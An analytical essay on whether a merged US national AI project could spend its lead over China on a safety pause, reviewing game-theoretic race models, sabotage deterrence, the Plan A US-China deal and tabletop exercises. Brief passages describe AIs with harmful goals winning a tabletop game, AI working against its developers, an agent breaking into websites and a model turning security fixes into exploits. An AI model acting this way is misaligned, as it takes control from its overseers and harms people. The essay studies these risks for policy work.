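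Time also helps people outside the labs prepare. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems to strengthen their networks. They may need that time, because Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could take public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A pause would delay the next, more dangerous American model, but it would not lengthen this window, because Chinese developers would reach today's American capabilities on the same date whether or not the project stopped.

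Alignment research is harder to fit into a few months, unless AI can do most of it. Suppose the necessary work would take people two years without AI. A project that paused for three months could finish it only if AI made the research eight times faster. If AI only doubled the speed, the project would complete six months' worth of the work.

The timing of the pause would matter as much as its length. A project with a six-month lead would get AI researchers of that quality about six months before China did. If it used the first three months for alignment, it could do the two years' work and still have three months of its lead left. If it waited until China had similar AI researchers, China could use them to make its own models more capable throughout the pause, and each month would shrink the lead far more. The project would therefore do best to pause as soon as it had such researchers, but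 that is also when it would have had the least time to find out whether it could trust their work.

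## What mathematical models of races say about fewer competitors

Even a project with time to spare needs a reason to use it for safety. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when competitors would have such a reason. In most models of companies or countries racing to develop a dangerous technology, the race is safer with fewer competitors. This result is weaker support for a national merger than it seems, because China would still be in the race.

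### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. For example, if the winner chose *s* = 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

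A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, is the harm it sees in another team's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will therefore gamble if

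*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can stay in front as long as its safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, the gap divided by the enmity. Choosing less safety would add risk without improving its chance of winning, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the gap doubles, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

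### Six teams compared with two

Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety then equals the gap between its capability and that of the second-best team. The capabilities of *n* teams divide the range into *n* + 1 stretches of the same average length, so this gap averages 1/(*n* + 1). Reducing the number of teams from six to two therefore raises expected safety from 1/7 (about 0.14) to 1/3 (about 0.33).

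This matches the paper's formula, which for these values puts the probability of disaster at 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), or 86% with six teams and 67% with two. These percentages follow from the chosen values and are not forecasts. In the model, cutting the number of teams by two-thirds lowers the risk by 19 percentage points, but disaster remains more likely than not.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But their formula compares six teams with two, drawing every team's capability at random in both cases. A real merger removes some competitors and leaves the others' capabilities unchanged.

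Suppose five American labs have capabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, a Chinese lab has 0.75, and enmity is 0.5. Before a merger, the leader is 0.02 ahead of the next American lab and can maintain a safety level of only 0.04. If the merged project is as capable as its best lab was, it is 0.15 ahead of the Chinese lab and can maintain a safety level of 0.30. If the Chinese lab, rather than an American one, had a capability of 0.88, the merger would not change the leader's safety level unless pooling the labs made them more capable.

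The merger could also change enmity. Only the runner-up's enmity matters in this version of the model, because it determines whether the runner-up would gamble. If China saw the merger as preparation for military dominance and its enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the project's safety would be 0.15 rather than 0.30, which is still higher than the 0.04 before the merger. But if the second American lab had been 0.10 behind the leader, safety before the merger would have been 0.20, and the merger would have lowered it to 0.15.

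American labs are currently much closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so a merger would widen the gap between the leading project and its nearest competitor. Enmity would have to rise in the same proportion as that gap to cancel the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend joint projects to reduce enmity between nations, but a purely American merger would not have that effect.

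### What the competitors know

How much a merger helps depends on what teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which cutting corners can easily decide the winner (*µ* = 1, *e* = 1) and to one in which capability matters much more and enmity is lower (*µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5).

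| Probability of disaster | Corner-cutting decides: six teams | Corner-cutting decides: two teams | Capability decides: six teams | Capability decides: two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing | 83% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams know only their own capability | 86% | 67% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Teams know every capability | 86% | 67% | 25% | 10% |

Having fewer teams makes the race more dangerous in one case, when capability decides the race and each team knows only its own capability. A team then takes risks only if it knows it is weak. The strongest team is rarely weak when six compete, but sometimes is when only two do. When teams know each other's capabilities, even a very strong leader takes risks if its rival is close, which is why the last row shows much more danger.

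Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two countries. Country *i*'s performance is *kᵢ*, its capability minus its safety, and its probability of winning is

exp(*mkᵢ*) / (exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably better performance wins. With a performance lead of 0.15, a country wins 54% of the time if *m* is 1 and 82% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a country's chances more. When *m* is infinite, the leader's safety is again Δ/*e*.

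Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In their main simulation, secrecy becomes safer once *m* passes about 6. A country that learns it is far behind may stop competing, but one that learns it is close has more reason to cut corners on safety. A merged project might therefore make the race safer by proving that it has a long lead, but if its lead is short, it might be safer to keep that secret.

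Secrecy can also lead a country to believe it is losing when it isn't. The paper's example is the late 1950s, when the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, and when it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

### How the leader's own enmity can make it reckless

Once luck can defeat the leader, the leader's own enmity matters too. For example, a completely safe project that leads in performance by 0.15 has an 82% chance of winning when *m* is 10. Lowering its safety to 0.9 would raise that chance to 92%. If the rival's safety stays at 0.9, a project with an enmity of 0.2 values staying safe at 0.95 and lowering its safety at 0.89, so it stays safe. With an enmity of 1, the values are 0.82 and 0.83, so it lowers its safety. The project switches at an enmity of about 0.85.

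At that point, the project accepts a 10% chance that winning ends in disaster in order to make winning more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Some officials already describe the race this way. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". A merger that put people who think this way in control could lengthen the lead but make the leading project less cautious.

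Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. If both countries' safety counts equally, a project with a safety of 0.9 and a rival with 0.1 have an overall safety of 0.5. Each country benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. A careful American project would have less reason to spend its lead on safety if a Chinese accident could cause the same disaster.

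### When the country behind gambles

In these models, each country makes one decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models two countries that learn over time. Each country has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A country at the highest level can deploy safely and win. Below that level, deploying the most powerful version it can build is the riskiest choice.

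Whether a larger gap makes the race safer depends on what the laggard can do with its technology and how much it fears losing. If its fear is moderate, or its technology is too weak to win, it waits, and the race is safer than one between equals. But a laggard that greatly fears losing and has a fair chance of winning will gamble. The race then becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance at less risk.

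Stafford and colleagues find that a leader facing a reckless laggard may take more risks itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A merger might persuade China to stop competing if it left China far behind, but it could make a pause more dangerous if China were behind but still capable, and more afraid of losing.

In the draft's three-competitor case, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a single leader with two laggards or a three-way tie, at intermediate levels of enmity and capability. A single clear leader is therefore not always the safest arrangement. This comparison does not settle whether a merger would help, because a merger also removes a competitor.

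An experiment with human players supports the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a company forward one step, while an unsafe move took it forward one and a half but raised its own risk of a setback (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe moves. However, they risked only their own position, and the prospect of a disaster that harmed everyone might also deter a laggard in a real race.

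Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can increase the danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. Neither country deploys the most powerful available version if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both deploy it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make disaster more likely overall, because both countries would start deploying a version they would otherwise have held back. Further improvements would then reduce the danger.

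A national project could fall into this trap if it spent a few months on alignment, made some progress and treated that as enough to deploy. Sharing the results with China could have the same effect there. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold safety findings until those findings would reduce the risk substantially. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a different kind of sharing, in which the leader gives the laggard other technical discoveries in return for not pursuing the dangerous technology. When the rewards of winning are high, such a deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

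### Recent models of the AI race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) covers market structure more directly than earlier models. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win.

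Dziuda finds that consolidation can sometimes help. Extra resources make AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms they can also improve safety, because the firms have more to spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This supports having fewer firms, but not necessarily a single one under government control.

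*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower the labs would go if they stopped competing. In its example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. A single owner of all three labs would face the same joint payoff, so it should choose the same pace, but the labs would also slow to that pace under the common rule without merging.

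The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. In the model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety but could otherwise race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. On these assumptions, a merged project would get much less from its lead by putting more computing power into alignment while keeping up its speed than by slowing down.

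The example is limited because the three labs are its only competitors. A common rule gives them 51 extra months, more than six times an eight-month lead over China. Gan also finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. A merged American project would be in a similar position if China did not slow down too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how two competitors might both hold back without merging. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The firms can race all the time or follow a pattern called pacing, in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader spends its lead this way because a disaster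 would end its own profits.

For two equally advanced firms, pacing pays at least as well as racing when the rate of disaster from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, and *α* − *β* is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If safety advances at half of top speed and racing makes profits grow by 10% a year, the threshold is a 5% risk of disaster per year. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, and when it is high, only pacing lasts.

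Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In that case, an American leader might pause if the danger were high enough, whether or not the labs had merged. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that breaks the pattern can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A secret national project would give China more reason to worry that the United States was building such a lead.

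*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a frontrunner and a laggard a choice between racing and a moratorium. Racing lowers a country's safety from 1 to 0.85 but improves its odds of winning. With a capability lead of 0.3 and a technological uncertainty of 0.1, the model's formulas give the frontrunner a 95% chance of winning if both countries stop. By racing alone, the frontrunner could raise its chance only to 99%, while the laggard could raise its own from 5% to 18%. The laggard therefore has more to gain from racing, if it doesn't mind the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the choice of when to deploy. More testing raises the probability of alignment from almost zero towards certainty, but it gives the rival a chance to deploy first.

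### Politics inside the project

All these models treat each competitor as having one set of preferences, but a merged project would contain research teams, officials, soldiers and perhaps private investors. If its teams raced one another, as Hadshar and Davidson fear, Armstrong and colleagues' formula would apply inside the project too. With a gap of 0.02 and an enmity of 0.2, the leading team would choose a safety of only 0.10. The formula leaves out the project's director, who could overrule both teams.

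The models also limit what a leader can do with its advantage. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader puts its whole lead into safety because it cannot use the lead for anything else. The model therefore assumes an answer to the most important question about a national project, whether its leaders would rather spend their lead on safety or exploit it. Most of the models also leave out sabotage and assume that a leader knows how dangerous its own system is, although real test results may be ambiguous.

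The leaders' personal incentives could also differ from the country's. An official who ordered a six-month pause would take the blame if China caught up, but might get no credit for preventing a disaster that nobody could prove would have happened. Losing the race would therefore be worse for the official than for the country as a whole, and safety would benefit the official less.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors come closest to modelling a government project. According to UChicago Harris, they find that a publicly sponsored project designed to put safety before speed could improve the outcome and encourage private competitors to be more careful. But a project created to win the race, like the one the US-China commission recommended to Congress, would have no such effect on its competitors.

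## What a foreign rival could do while the project slows down

During an American pause, China could carry on and catch up, merge its own labs, steal the project's models, sabotage the project, or agree to slow down as well. The mathematical models mostly cover only a rival's choice of how much risk to take with its own AI. China's choice would depend largely on how far behind it was. A country that is a few months behind can hope to win by working hard, while one that expects to lose decisively has more reason to steal or attack.

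### Carrying on and catching up

China could keep developing AGI, as Germany kept building battleships when Britain slowed its own construction before the First World War. A six-month pause would cut an eight-month lead to two months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A visible American pause would strengthen that belief.

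Washington is also trying to slow China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it wants to build its own. He adds that it is probably many years behind in doing so. Bessent was defending his own government's policy, but if he is right, China has put self-reliance ahead of catching up quickly, and a pause would use up less of the lead.

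China could also pool its labs. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, credits the Chinese state with considerable capacity to direct firms, finance infrastructure and allocate land and power. China would have to work only a third faster than before to erase an eight-month lead during a six-month pause. If moving people and computers into one project took China a year, a merger that began with the American pause would finish too late to help, but one that began when the American labs merged might be ready in time.

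### Stealing the models or attacking the project

A longer lead would give the project more time, but it would also alarm China more. Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case against racing on this problem in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs that make people want to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so Chinese leaders who shared these beliefs would see a nearly successful American project as a threat to their country's survival.

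Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States faces a dilemma. If China can spy on the project, it can steal the models and keep pace. If it can't, it may use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. China would have to strike before the project succeeded.

They consider three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war:

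- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race.
- The project might stay secret, which they, like Harris and Harris, think unlikely.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that no time remained for safety.

The project might need a longer lead to pause safely than China would tolerate without attacking, which is a serious problem for the merger argument.

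The dilemma is less strict than it looks, however. Chinese spies might learn that the project had paused without managing to copy its models. An attack on American soil would also risk nuclear retaliation, and Chinese leaders might not know how close the project was to success. Katzke and Futerman say that Chinese policy is hard to predict. They show that an attack could be rational under certain assumptions, but not that China would attack.

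A pause could increase the danger by keeping the project vulnerable for longer. If the project was three months from superintelligence and paused for six, China would have nine months in which an attack could still work. The extra months would also give diplomats time to offer reassurance, but China would need some way to tell a real pause from secret work.

Protecting the project against theft could make it easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman note that strict security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single strike could do more damage. Strict security might also put off talented researchers, and it may still fail to prevent theft, since even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

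Katzke and Futerman argue that one country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise see the danger coming and respond. But that speed would leave little time to develop new methods of controlling the AI. Even a controlled superintelligence could give the few people in charge enough power to overthrow American democracy.

### Threatening sabotage

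In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of attack to restrain the leading country. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat is believable because sabotage would be relatively easy.

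If threats of sabotage made each country hold back, the project's time for safety work would no longer depend on its lead. Each country could keep holding back for as long as the threats remained believable. But a country that pauses alone keeps its models and computers and can restart at any time, so China might see the pause as preparation for a final sprint.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the security such a standoff would need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built in the near future to cause human extinction by default. In their version, labs must be secure enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but not so secure that governments can't watch and sabotage one another's projects. Aschenbrenner wants a national project to be far more secure than that. If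 China expected American security to become impenetrable, it would have a reason to strike sooner.

Barnett and Scher compare the standoff with three other futures:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies continue under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
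| Countries build an "off switch" and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In their second scenario, the US government races for unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They think this project could apply safeguards centrally and stop dangerous models from spreading, but they consider its overall risk unacceptable. They rate the danger of losing control no lower than if the companies were allowed to continue, and the danger of war higher.

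These ratings are judgments, and people less pessimistic about alignment would rate the scenarios differently. Barnett and Scher also define the project as one that races, so their ratings apply mainly to a merger created to win and less to a project that stopped to do safety work. They leave open, as a question for research, how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous and change course.

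### Agreeing to slow down

Barnett and Scher prefer an international agreement, as do Katzke and Futerman. Many supporters of a race think an agreement is unrealistic because each country would cheat. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead creates a trust dilemma, in which both countries would most like to hold back together and each would race only if it expected the other to.

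Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 0 to the country that races and 2 to the other. That must be a slip, because it would make holding back the better choice in every case. With those two numbers swapped, the example fits their argument. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A country should therefore hold back if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. On this basis, they argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

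But the threshold depends heavily on how bad it is for a country to hold back alone. The example treats this outcome as only slightly worse than a race, although Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. If holding back alone were worth −50 rather than 0, a country would need to be more than 86% confident before holding back.

Aschenbrenner argues against an early treaty because a country could break it and win within months. Governments do sometimes cheat on arms treaties, as the Soviet Union did when it kept a secret germ weapons programme after signing a ban. The situation is also a trust dilemma only if both countries prefer joint restraint to winning alone, and a president who thought superintelligence was easy to control might prefer to win alone.

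Katzke and Futerman give another example of what an agreement could change. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would lead them not to build, even with some risk of cheating.

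An agreement would be easier to verify if superintelligence projects were easy to distinguish from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman think they would be, because the projects would need enormous data centres and no part of the economy would depend on them until they succeeded. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power. The distinction already looks less clear in 2026, since companies sell the same kind of models that they use to develop new ones.

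### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* uses a detailed story to recommend a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal is meant to make cheating slow enough to detect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how it would work.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that inspectors from both countries could monitor. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. Companies would keep training models up to a capability limit, which the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop development at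 AIs about as capable as the best human minds, keep those AIs in secure data centres, and use them for alignment research.

Under the plan, a country that cheated would have very few chips, which addresses Aschenbrenner's concern. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. By a rough calculation, a country that could break out in two months with all its chips would need about 11 years with 1.5% of them, if computing power were the only limit. If better algorithms made the chips ten times more productive, it would need only 13 months. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this danger and called for limits on sharing research. Another replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms.

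Each country would be able to disable the other's computers, to discourage either from openly breaking the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, with chips that stop working unless China keeps sending an encrypted message. The Chinese data centres would be in Canada.

If the deal with China held, it would provide years for safety work, far more than any lead measured in 2026 could. It wouldn't require a merger, because the existing companies would keep training the models. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government would leave such dangerous technology to private companies. Even if that reader is right, the extra time would still come from the deal.

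Friedman reports that the people who proposed the plan individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. His main objection is that a shared fear is not enough to produce a deal. The plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Astral Codex Ten's explanation supports his point, since it predicts that China would agree partly because it is losing and would benefit from a forced tie.

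Friedman also notes that much of the verification work has not started or is behind schedule, by the project's own assessment. He warns that easily destroyed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. He would begin with narrower measures, such as hotlines and limited inspections.

Forethought objects that if the deal failed, both countries would have accumulated far more computing power, so an intelligence explosion could be much faster than if they had never made the agreement. That matters little to someone who is 99% sure that an explosion would cause extinction. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an explosion, could reasonably think the plan would make things worse. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, faults the AI Futures Project's plan for having no decision-making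 procedures. That would matter whenever the two governments disagreed about whether the next increase in capabilities was safe.

### What China has said and done in 2026

No agreement reported by late November 2026 limits how quickly the United States or China may develop AI. In May, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Around the same time, the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool.

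China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, China's Foreign Ministry announced another round for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

Chinese officials have since called for broader cooperation. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China wanted to continue the talks but also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quoted Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying in October that the two countries should keep AI under human control and discuss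 rules that could apply worldwide. These statements suggest that China is willing to negotiate, but it gave up nothing by making them. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a joint system that exposed sensitive research.

The incident channel would not reveal what either country was training. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. A warning about such an incident could prevent a misunderstanding.

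Before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said their dialogue would also cover methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would restrict how armies use AI, but labs could still build more capable systems.

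Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations, yet VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent was clearer in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), where he called the American labs "our shield" and said the best protection against foreign AI was for them to keep their "substantial lead". An official who sees the lead as protection against China would need a strong reason to give up part of it.

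McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. Sharing test methods could still help, because a joint pause would require both governments to recognise the same signs of danger. Each government would also need a way to check that the other had stopped, which in Plan A means letting foreign inspectors into both countries' data centres.

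## What players and scenario writers have done with a lead

Officials and researchers have rehearsed some of these choices in tabletop exercises. Players act as governments or AI labs in an invented crisis and decide what to do, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. There seems to be no published count of how often the leading side slowed down in any of the main series. The published accounts are more useful for understanding what influenced the players' decisions.

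### Games with officials and researchers

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that are all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that facilitators noticed over 43 games in four years, the last of them in July 2024. The findings depend on the facilitators' memories, and they probably remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

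TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had used its position to hold China back by blocking all chip exports to the country, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Because the moderator decided how dangerous the move was, the game is better evidence of the players' instincts than of how China would respond.

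RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs shorter exercises about AGI crises. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds.

Some of these exercises test how a government reacts to a disaster rather than what it does with a lead. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other specialists took part, about an AI-generated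 virus that escapes and causes a pandemic.

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closer to the choice a national project would face. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in another *Infinite Potential* report. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have crossed the threshold to AGI and asks for direct government support. The US government might well consider creating a national project at that point, although the players only had to recommend a course of action to the president.

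Players' recommendations depended on which danger they took more seriously. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

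The belief that being first brings a lasting advantage is also a common reason for wanting a national project. An administration that merged the labs for that reason would probably appoint people who shared the belief, and such people leaned towards racing in Predd and colleagues' exercises. They might change their minds if they saw an AI working against its developers. Two Moonshots doesn't test that, because its crisis is about China's programme and a company's claim. The players also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and the leaders of a merged project would find that easier.

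The AI Futures Project's tabletop games run longer, at six hours or more. One version begins about nine months before superintelligence, and one player controls the AIs, whose goals may be harmful, harmless or a mixture. In a game resembling the group's Plan A, the negotiated slowdown with China, the American president was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause, and the humans easily kept control. In another game, China was the worried and competent country, and the American players acted as they thought the real government and labs would. The United States was in the lead and did not share China's fears, so China had nothing to offer it, and the AIs won.

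The United States had the stronger position in both games but slowed down only in the one where its president already wanted to. Two games can't show how often that would happen, but they illustrate how much a game's result can depend on the beliefs its designers give the leader.

### What a game can show

Games bring out options and pressures that people overlook on paper. In one AI Futures game, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan became more important because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining computing power, which someone planning a long pause might not have considered. Predd and colleagues' players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether a claimed AGI gave its owner a durable advantage, since the right response depended on the answer.

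Even if the organisers published a count of decisions, readers could not use it to estimate how likely a real government is to slow down. If the leading team had paused in 20 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, for example, the real chance of a pause would not necessarily be 47%. The games were variations on one design, and nobody had picked the players to represent a future administration. People who accept an invitation to such a game may also worry about AI more than most officials do.

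The outcome of a game partly reflects the facilitator's opinions, because the facilitator has to settle questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether three months of alignment work makes a system safe or whether China attacks. A pause will look like a waste of a lead if the facilitator thinks alignment is easy, and the players who race will lose if the facilitator thinks it is very hard.

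A two-hour session also leaves out pressures that build up slowly. The leader of a real project, deciding whether to extend a pause, would face an intelligence agency that had spent six months reading a rival's messages with the new model, and members of Congress asking why the expensive national project had stopped. Short games may be more realistic for an intelligence explosion, when officials might have only days to decide.

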